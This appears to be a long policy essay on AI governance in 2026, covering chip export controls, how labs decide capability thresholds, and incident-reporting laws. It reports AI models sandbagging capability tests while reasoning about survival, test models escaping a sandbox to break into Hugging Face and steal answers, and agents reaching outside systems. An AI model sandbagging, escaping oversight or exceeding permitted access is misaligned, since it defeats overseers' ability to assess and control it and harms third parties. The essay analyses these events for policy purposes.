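Export controls apply to goods that cross a border or change hands. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia can send its training data over the internet and download the finished model. The chips stay in Malaysia and the developer never owns them, so a rule about shipping chips to China does not by itself apply. Smuggling the chips into China, by contrast, clearly breaks the rule. American authorities suspect the Singapore-based company Megaspeed of doing this.

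In its 2023 rule, the bureau already cited credible reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. To address the subsidiaries, it required a licence for shipments to any company, wherever the chips were going, if the company or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. This requirement is separate from the suspended affiliates rule, which concerns companies on the Entity List. On remote access to data centers, the bureau only asked cloud companies and others to comment on possible regulations.

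Even the rule on subsidiaries became uncertain. In May 2025, the administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for licensing chip exports worldwide. Quartz (2026) reports that this created an opening for Chinese AI companies, which may have bought advanced chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the bureau issued guidance on May 31, 2026, confirming its position that the licence requirement for such subsidiaries had been in force since 2023.

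The guidance did not require existing data centers to switch off their chips. It said that "bona fide operators" could continue to use them until further notice, but did not define the term (Holland & Knight, 2026).

Technopolis News reports that leading Chinese models show signs of having been trained on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. An export lawyer it cites thinks the training may have happened in data centers outside China. If so, some of the most important uses of these chips required no smuggling. However, the evidence is too indirect to show how much training took place abroad or whether it broke any rule.

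### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The bureau did not address renting until November 2026, when it issued a rule to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule still regulates the chips, not the rental service. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to Chinese companies or the other foreign customers the rule covers.

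An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center can provide about 757 of them before it crosses the threshold. Those chips could repeat DeepSeek V3's training, which took 2.8 million chip-hours, in about five months. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take the same chips more than ten years, if they ran at 40 percent of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The threshold therefore restricts the largest projects much more than efficient ones.

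Morrison Foerster describe several features that make the rule harder to avoid:

- Data centers that are networked to work as a unified whole count together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing linked chips between buildings.
- The rule covers later changes of use, including by a company that was not part of the original sale.
- Putting the chips inside a foreign-made product does not remove them from the rule.
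- Exporters need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying companies with American headquarters or parents.

Data centers that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for operators that want to buy newer chips, but weaker for those that already have all the chips they need.

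A customer could still rent from several unconnected data centers, each below the limit. This would be inconvenient for training one model, since the chips have to exchange data, but would work well for running copies of a finished model. The limit also counts only arithmetic, not memory bandwidth, the same omission that made the H20 attractive. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but 43 percent more memory bandwidth, so a data center can replace H100s with H200s and provide a faster service without moving closer to the limit.

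### Congress and the position in December 2026

Some members of Congress want the law itself to cover remote access, instead of relying on conditions attached to chip exports. Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill to do this, arguing that physical controls let China "access our tech through the cloud", ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports. The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but the Senate has not passed it.

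Congress is closer to acting on chip sales. In July 2026, lawmakers moved three export-control measures into the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Banking Committee Chair Tim Scott signaled support for the measures on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

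The main proposal, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Another Senate proposal would have the Commerce Department track chips after export, and a third would press allies to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Congress had not passed the defense bill by early December. For now, Nvidia can apply for licences to sell the H200 in China, although it has stopped shipping the chip there.

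## Capability triggers: who decides that a model has become dangerous

Safety frameworks describe what a dangerous model could do, and someone at the company has to decide whether a particular model fits the description, often shortly before a planned release. The frameworks rarely set a numerical limit like those in chip export rules, which anyone with a chip's specifications can check.

### From a description to a rating

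OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model needs them even during development. OpenAI rates a model in four steps:

1. Staff describe the dangerous capability in words.
2. They choose automated tests as substitutes for it, and decide in advance which scores suggest that a model may have it.
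3. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and any other evidence. It can recommend a rating or ask for further research, such as laboratory studies.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

All four leave room for judgment. In biology, the High threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year is an improvement, because otherwise each advance in search engines and rival models would make a new model's extra help look smaller. But "meaningful" is no more precise than the wording Karnofsky criticized in 2024.

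The choice of test can matter as much as the wording. In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt would pass 56 percent of the time. If OpenAI allowed only one attempt, the same model would pass 5 percent of the time, and if it required eight successes out of 16, the model would almost never pass. OpenAI's rule is cautious, but outsiders would have trouble judging that from a table of passes and failures.

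A model may also deliberately underperform on capability tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did so on biology or chemistry questions. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

Anthropic once tried to settle more of this in advance. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company stopped specifying its tests beforehand in October 2024 and dropped some fixed figures, including a sixfold safety buffer. Instead, it had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, a change from what Kaplow calls a rule to what he calls a standard. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its best tests changed too often for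 the board to approve each one.

Executives make the final decision at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can act without it, although the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide, and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. These executives know the models better than any outsider and can act quickly, but they are also responsible for the products that rating a model as dangerous would delay.

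### Proving the danger or ruling it out

Capability tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, so whether safeguards apply depends on what the developer does when it is unsure. It can apply them only after evidence shows that the model has crossed the threshold, or it can apply them unless evidence shows that the model has not.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" protections, which are stronger security measures and filters against helping people make weapons. The company had not determined that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. The wording of its 2024 policy also supported adding the protections, because it required the company to act if it couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold.

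The protection still depended on what the ASL-3 security standard required, which Anthropic could change. About a week before the release, it narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by defeating its filters than from an employee who stole it. The argument is reasonable, though the timing was awkward.

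An invented example shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Suppose the threshold is 2.0 on some scale, and a test measures models with a standard error of 0.4. Suppose also that the developer wants 95 percent confidence before it concludes that a model has or hasn't reached the threshold.

| Test result | Safeguards required only if crossing is proved | Safeguards required unless crossing is ruled out |
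|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | No | No |
| 1.7 | No | Yes |
| 2.3 | No | Yes |
| 2.8 | Yes | Yes |

For any result between about 1.34 and 2.66, whether the trigger is met depends on who bears the burden of proof. A test with a standard error of 0.1 would narrow that range to 1.84–2.16.

The burden of proof also affects a developer's incentive to build better tests. A developer that must rule out danger has a reason to want a precise test, because it can spare the developer unnecessary safeguards. But if the duty to act begins only when danger is proven, a developer that never builds a good test may never have to act.

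### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, a level that includes automating whole attacks "against reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but decided it could not rule out the possibility.

OpenAI based the decision on three tests, which covered professional hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. It considered strong results on all three necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the tests were easier than real attacks. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, completing 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor. However, it solved none of the separate multi-stage challenges from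 the security company Irregular. If OpenAI had required proof, it could reasonably have rated the model below High.

Caution burdened legitimate users. OpenAI added a monitor to detect dangerous cybersecurity requests and answers. On deliberately difficult examples, only about 24 percent of the answers it flagged belonged to the categories OpenAI wanted to catch. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more dangerous cases, and let security professionals keep advanced access by verifying their identity.

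OpenAI's framework lists safeguards for a model rated High for cybersecurity capability, including safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these misalignment safeguards. If so, the release would also have broken California law, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

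OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when High cybersecurity capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had already given this explanation in the system card, where it called the framework's wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy tests, that internal experts agreed, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

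The table's literal wording supports the Midas Project's reading. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column describing the risk, while the column listing the safeguards contains no such condition. The framework's purpose gives some support to OpenAI's reading, because the safeguards are meant to reduce the risk in the neighboring column, and that risk involves both capabilities. Unlike Nvidia, which had defended its chips by the letter of the export rules, OpenAI appealed to the purpose of its framework, while its critics relied on the wording.

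An appendix to the framework makes OpenAI's position harder to defend. It lists several arguments that can show misalignment safeguards are sufficient, including that the model cannot act autonomously, and suggests long-range autonomy tests as evidence. Even if the duty covered every High model, OpenAI could have met it by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, but OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for this. Treating autonomy as part of the trigger meant that OpenAI no longer had to prove the model lacked it.

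OpenAI thus used different burdens of proof for two questions about the same model:

| Question | Evidence | Answer if OpenAI must rule it out | Answer if someone must prove it | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity capability? | Passed three internal tests, but solved none of one outside set | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long-range autonomy? | Proxy tests and expert judgment | Probably yes | No | No |

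If OpenAI had required proof for both, it would not have needed the new cybersecurity safeguards. If it had instead asked whether it could rule out both, it would probably have needed the misalignment safeguards, even on its own reading of the framework. OpenAI did monitor internal use of the model and thought the results suggested a low tendency toward misalignment, but it conceded that this monitoring happened after the fact and would not have been adequate for the formal safeguards report.

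The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release, as SB 53 would have allowed. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law required so little. The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

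### Whether the Hugging Face models were Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger model that it had not released had both escaped from a test environment. They had then broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Critics argued that the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

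A model can meet the Critical definition in either of two ways. The first concerns "zero-day" exploits, attacks using flaws defenders do not yet know about. The second concerns planning and carrying out a whole attack.

| Wording in the framework | Why the models may have met it | Why they may not have |
|---|---|---|
| First way: zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" | They used a previously unknown flaw to escape | The definition may require more severe flaws too |
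| First way: "many hardened real-world critical systems" | They got out of OpenAI's environment and into Hugging Face | Two systems may not be "many", and may not be "critical" |
| Second way: "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | They found their own route to another company's data | The strategy may not have been novel, or the targets hardened |
| Second way: "only a high level desired goal" | Their assignment was a test, and they reportedly worked alone for days | Little room for doubt, if the reports are right |

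Johnston thought that a plain reading made the models Critical, but he noted that "of all severity levels" might require a model to find the most serious kinds of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control over the core of an operating system. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Calvin as saying that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if the breach did not count, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

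The doubt about severity affects only the first way of meeting the definition. The second doesn't mention severity, so OpenAI would need a different argument there, probably about what counts as "novel" or "hardened". The critics have the better case on the second, but one incident is weak evidence for the first, which requires success against many systems.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the Critical definition. It called the incident unprecedented and said it was conducting a thorough review with external advisors, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report afterwards. OpenAI did later give a Critical cybersecurity rating to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

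For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI asked whether it could rule out the higher rating. If it had asked the same question about the July models, they would very probably have been rated Critical. A High rating led to monitoring and identity checks, while a Critical rating would have meant halting development. A company has more reason to read a trigger narrowly when the resulting duty is more burdensome, though nothing OpenAI has said shows that this was its reason.

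The breach also revived the February dispute. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and models that worked alone for days would seem to have long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's own reading, that combination required misalignment safeguards. Johnston asked where those safeguards were, and OpenAI's statement to Fortune did not address this.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

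Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, because other dangerous capabilities could then appear faster than the company could prepare for them. It added the threshold in 2024, split it in two in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy as version 3 in February 2026, and revised the threshold again in April and July. According to Anthropic, the July text was still in force in December.

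Under that text, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met by a "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.
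- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much training compute and algorithms that are three times better, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. At double the rate, a year would bring a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, increase. Researchers who work twice as fast would not necessarily double the rate of progress, since they also need compute for experiments.

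The July revision clarified that the threshold is not met when AI helps a great deal but overall progress does not speed up. Suppose progress used to run at 10 units a year, would have slowed to four without AI as good ideas became harder to find, and is 10 with AI. Research is moving 2.5 times as fast as it would without AI, but no faster than it used to. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the beginning of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace might simply continue. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

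Repeated revisions can make a company look as if it is changing a threshold as its models approach it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects developers that cross a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change it or find some other way to ignore it, though he would prefer that they honor it. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after the revision, so if the new wording was meant to avoid the trigger, it did so only briefly.

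### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's evidence on this threshold has been contested since the first version 3 risk report, in February 2026. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The report included a survey of how staff used the models, and METR criticized its sample size, the framing of its questions and how little detail staff were asked to give.

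By August, models were scoring too high on Anthropic's best task-based tests for the results to be informative, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company therefore had to estimate how much faster its research was moving. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), but a model can write most of the code without doubling the pace of research.

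Anthropic's public *Risk Report* (2026) stated that AI had sped up the company's work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it also considered it "plausible" that the overall figure exceeded two.

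METR, which saw the private version, calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

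The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold, which readers most needed to know. No available measurement can reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2.00, so reporting only whether the estimate was above or below the threshold makes an uncertain judgment look like a clear result.

### METR's assessment and Anthropic's determination

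METR published its own assessment alongside that review on November 5, after spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

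The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole.

Outsiders can't resolve these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redacted information "could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is plausible, and METR was free to disclose that redactions had been made. Still, readers have to trust METR's judgment of the hidden evidence, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

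In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public version of the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. At that point, Anthropic had told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

In a filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, which based the determination on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. One day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns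 a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

The word "expect" made the November determination possible. Other standards would have given different answers on the same evidence:

| Standard | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that progress has already doubled | Not met | Anthropic did not claim this |
| Anthropic observes or expects a doubling | Not met, in Anthropic's judgment | Met |
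| Anthropic cannot rule out a doubling | Met, since Anthropic thought it plausible | Met |

If Anthropic had applied the precautionary standard it used for Claude Opus 4, it would have declared the threshold met at least three months earlier. A trigger that required proof might still not have been met in November. A trigger based on expectations leaves time to prepare, but it relies heavily on the company's own forecasts, which outsiders have little chance to check.

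The declaration had milder consequences for Anthropic than a Critical rating would have had for OpenAI in July. Version 3 no longer contains Anthropic's promise to pause, and the threshold instead calls for measures such as ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of AI development. That may make it easier for Anthropic to be candid about crossing the threshold.

Anthropic's duty to get an outside review may not have started. It applies when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that the company concludes has crossed this threshold. But Anthropic's November determination relied on future models, and the company had just judged that Mythos 5.2 fell short. On a literal reading, the threshold has been met although no existing model has crossed it, so the review is not yet required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one anyway, and Anthropic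 had already shared the private August report with METR, although its policy did not require this.

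## Reporting duties: what counts as a release, an incident or a stake

When a developer judges a model dangerous, or a model causes harm, outsiders usually find out only if the developer reports it. A reporting duty depends on an event, such as a release or an accident, on a definition of what counts as that event, and on a deadline. Reporting is much less burdensome than halting development, but it can embarrass a company or delay a launch. Companies and their critics have argued over all three parts of the duty.

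### "Experimental" models and models that are not "frontier"

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model. It did not publish a model card, also called a system card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. One of those promises, the White House commitments of 2023, called for reports on "all new significant model public releases" within its scope.

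A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". Google's policy was to publish a report only once a model was no longer experimental, according to AIChief. On April 16, Google published a six-page card for the model, which it now called a "preview". *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available. A longer report appeared in late June, about three months after the first release, according to Fortune (2025). The same article reported that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, of a "breach of trust".

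The critics have the better reading of the White House pledge, which referred to public releases and did not exempt experimental ones. People could misuse the model as soon as they had access to it, whatever Google called it. Google's policy is still sensible in one way, because a report on a model that is still changing soon goes out of date. Google had also called earlier models experimental, so it probably did not choose the word to delay the report on this one.

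California's SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model. Whatever a developer calls the release, it has deployed a model once it lets a third party use, change or copy it, or combine it with other software. The definition excludes access whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model, so a developer could describe an experimental release as an evaluation by the public. That description would be plausible for a release to a few hundred invited testers, but not for a model that anyone can open in an app.

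OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025), although OpenAI had said that it beat some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, later said that GPT-4.1 did not surpass the company's o3 model in intelligence and added no new ways of interacting with a model.

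Whether the White House pledge required a report for GPT-4.1 depends on the meaning of "current industry frontier". The pledge covered models more powerful than that frontier, and listed GPT-4 as an example of it. If "current" meant 2023, GPT-4.1 needed a report because it was better than GPT-4. If the frontier moves with every release, OpenAI was right that GPT-4.1 didn't need one.

OpenAI published some safety results when it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May. On StrongReject, which tests how well a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards, GPT-4.1 scored 0.23, behind o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini, VentureBeat reports. It scored 0.96 on attempts written by people. A system card would have given customers information like the weak StrongReject score a month earlier.

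SB 53 defines a frontier model by training compute, so a developer cannot exempt a model by comparing it with the developer's own best product.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a model for months before releasing it, for example to write code or run experiments. SB 53 does not require a transparency report during that time. Large developers must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. These summaries go only to the state. The duty to report critical safety incidents also covers unreleased frontier models.

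The EU AI Act relies on the term "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time. Supplying it for distribution or use in a commercial activity is enough, even if nobody pays, so a free experimental release to European users counts.

The act is less clear about internal use. Under one of its recitals, a developer that builds a model into its own product and sells it in the EU has also placed the model on the market. The recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If an unreleased model writes most of the code for a public chatbot, its developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether that work is "essential".

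The act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service, except for "testing in real world conditions". A company can therefore try out ideas without complying with a product law each time. But if the exemption covers everything that happens during a test, the most capable models may also be outside the act for their first months.

### Test agents that reached outside systems

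In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported the story and raised the question of whether the act covers models that escape from testing.

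Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act does not cover models before they go on the market. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel calls the act "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing on the market. The act's text gives this view solid support, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

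The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. The act's text also supports this reading, since it requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. It also requires them to notify the Commission soon after they learn that a model will pass the compute threshold, which can happen before anyone outside the company has used it.

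The exception for real-world testing is less useful to the Commission than it looks. The act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data. This definition seems to be meant for planned trials, and neither company set out to test its models on outside organizations. A regulator could still argue that a test connected to the internet is not really inside a laboratory.

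The Commission's case is stronger for models already on sale. OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the Hugging Face hack. If it was on the EU market when OpenAI tested it, the exemption for testing before release does not apply. OpenAI had not released the other, more capable model, so it is a much better test of the exemption.

The Commission may not need to regulate the tests themselves. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). They expected formal proceedings to open in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. The Commission said only that it was assessing both companies' replies, and neither company immediately commented.

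### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists China and the EU as the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. SB 53 added California a few months later. It recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
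- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

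Whether a developer has to report a loss of control therefore depends largely on whether it causes physical injury. If a developer lost control of a model and it copied itself to a thousand servers, the developer would not have to report the loss of control unless somebody got hurt, though it might have to report any deception involved. If the model was operating a robot and the robot broke someone's finger, the event would clearly meet the definition and the developer would have to report it, even though the first event is much stronger evidence of the danger of AI.

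### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

Neither of the two best-known breaches of 2026 caused physical injury. One was the Hugging Face hack. In the other, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient or client records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

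| SB 53 category | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights, with injury | Not met: no injury | Not met: no injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Not met: far below 50 casualties or $1 billion | Not met, for the same reason |
| Loss of control, with injury | Not met: OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | Not met: no injury |
| Deception that subverts controls | Unclear | Met only if the model deceived OpenAI and the episode showed increased catastrophic risk |

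The Hugging Face break-in could realistically be reportable only under the deception category. The models certainly subverted OpenAI's controls, and an autonomous break-in at another company is some evidence of increased catastrophic risk. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to see whether the models would deceive their developer. But the category also requires "deceptive techniques", and exploiting a software flaw to get out of a test environment is not obviously deception. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the models also hid what they were doing from OpenAI's monitors.

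*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no AI breakout had clearly met California's definition by the end of November. If either incident had met it, and the model had also passed the compute threshold, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to tell the Office of Emergency Services, but not Hugging Face or the Australian government.

One reason for a narrow definition is that a state office that receives a report on every odd action by an AI agent may miss the serious ones. Another is that developers would spend time writing reports that nobody reads. But hacking another organization is rare and serious enough to report. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has called its failure to cover the OpenAI hack a mistake, Pho reports. OpenAI also wants the act to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI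 safety laws*).

### New York's narrower second version

From the start of 2027, Illinois' SB 315 will set the same 72-hour deadline as New York's RAISE Act. Fischer and Presta say both acts use essentially California's definition. Neither act would make a repeat of the Hugging Face hack clearly reportable, and if it was reportable, the only change would be that the report was due sooner.

The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul first signed had a broader definition. It covered several kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. It did not require an injury. Both kinds of event fit the Hugging Face hack well. A developer could still have disputed how much the hack revealed about future risk, but whether an escape was deceptive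 would not have mattered. New York dropped this wording when it brought its law closer to California's.

### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Commission guidance adds serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance is not binding.

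OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office, but experts disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the statutory definition arguably does not cover the hack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the hack was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories accept reporting duties across a model's entire lifecycle, not only after deployment, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code also sets deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A signatory would therefore find it awkward to argue that it has no duty to report hacking by a test model, even if the act leaves this unclear.

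OpenAI did not file a report about an earlier incident, in May 2026, when its agents got into RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the agents had used the site to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to gather public information, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Independent researchers made the incident public.

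Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) presents the missing report as a failure to follow EU rules, but adds that the act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. It suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That reading is defensible here, because a four-day freeze on registrations is not an irreversible disruption and a package registry may not be critical infrastructure. But a developer that reads the definition this way also decides which incidents the AI Office gets to assess.

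| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| RAISE Act, had it been in force | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Disputed, but OpenAI reported it | Unclear, and the harm was outside the EU | The AI Office | Without undue delay |

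### When the clock starts

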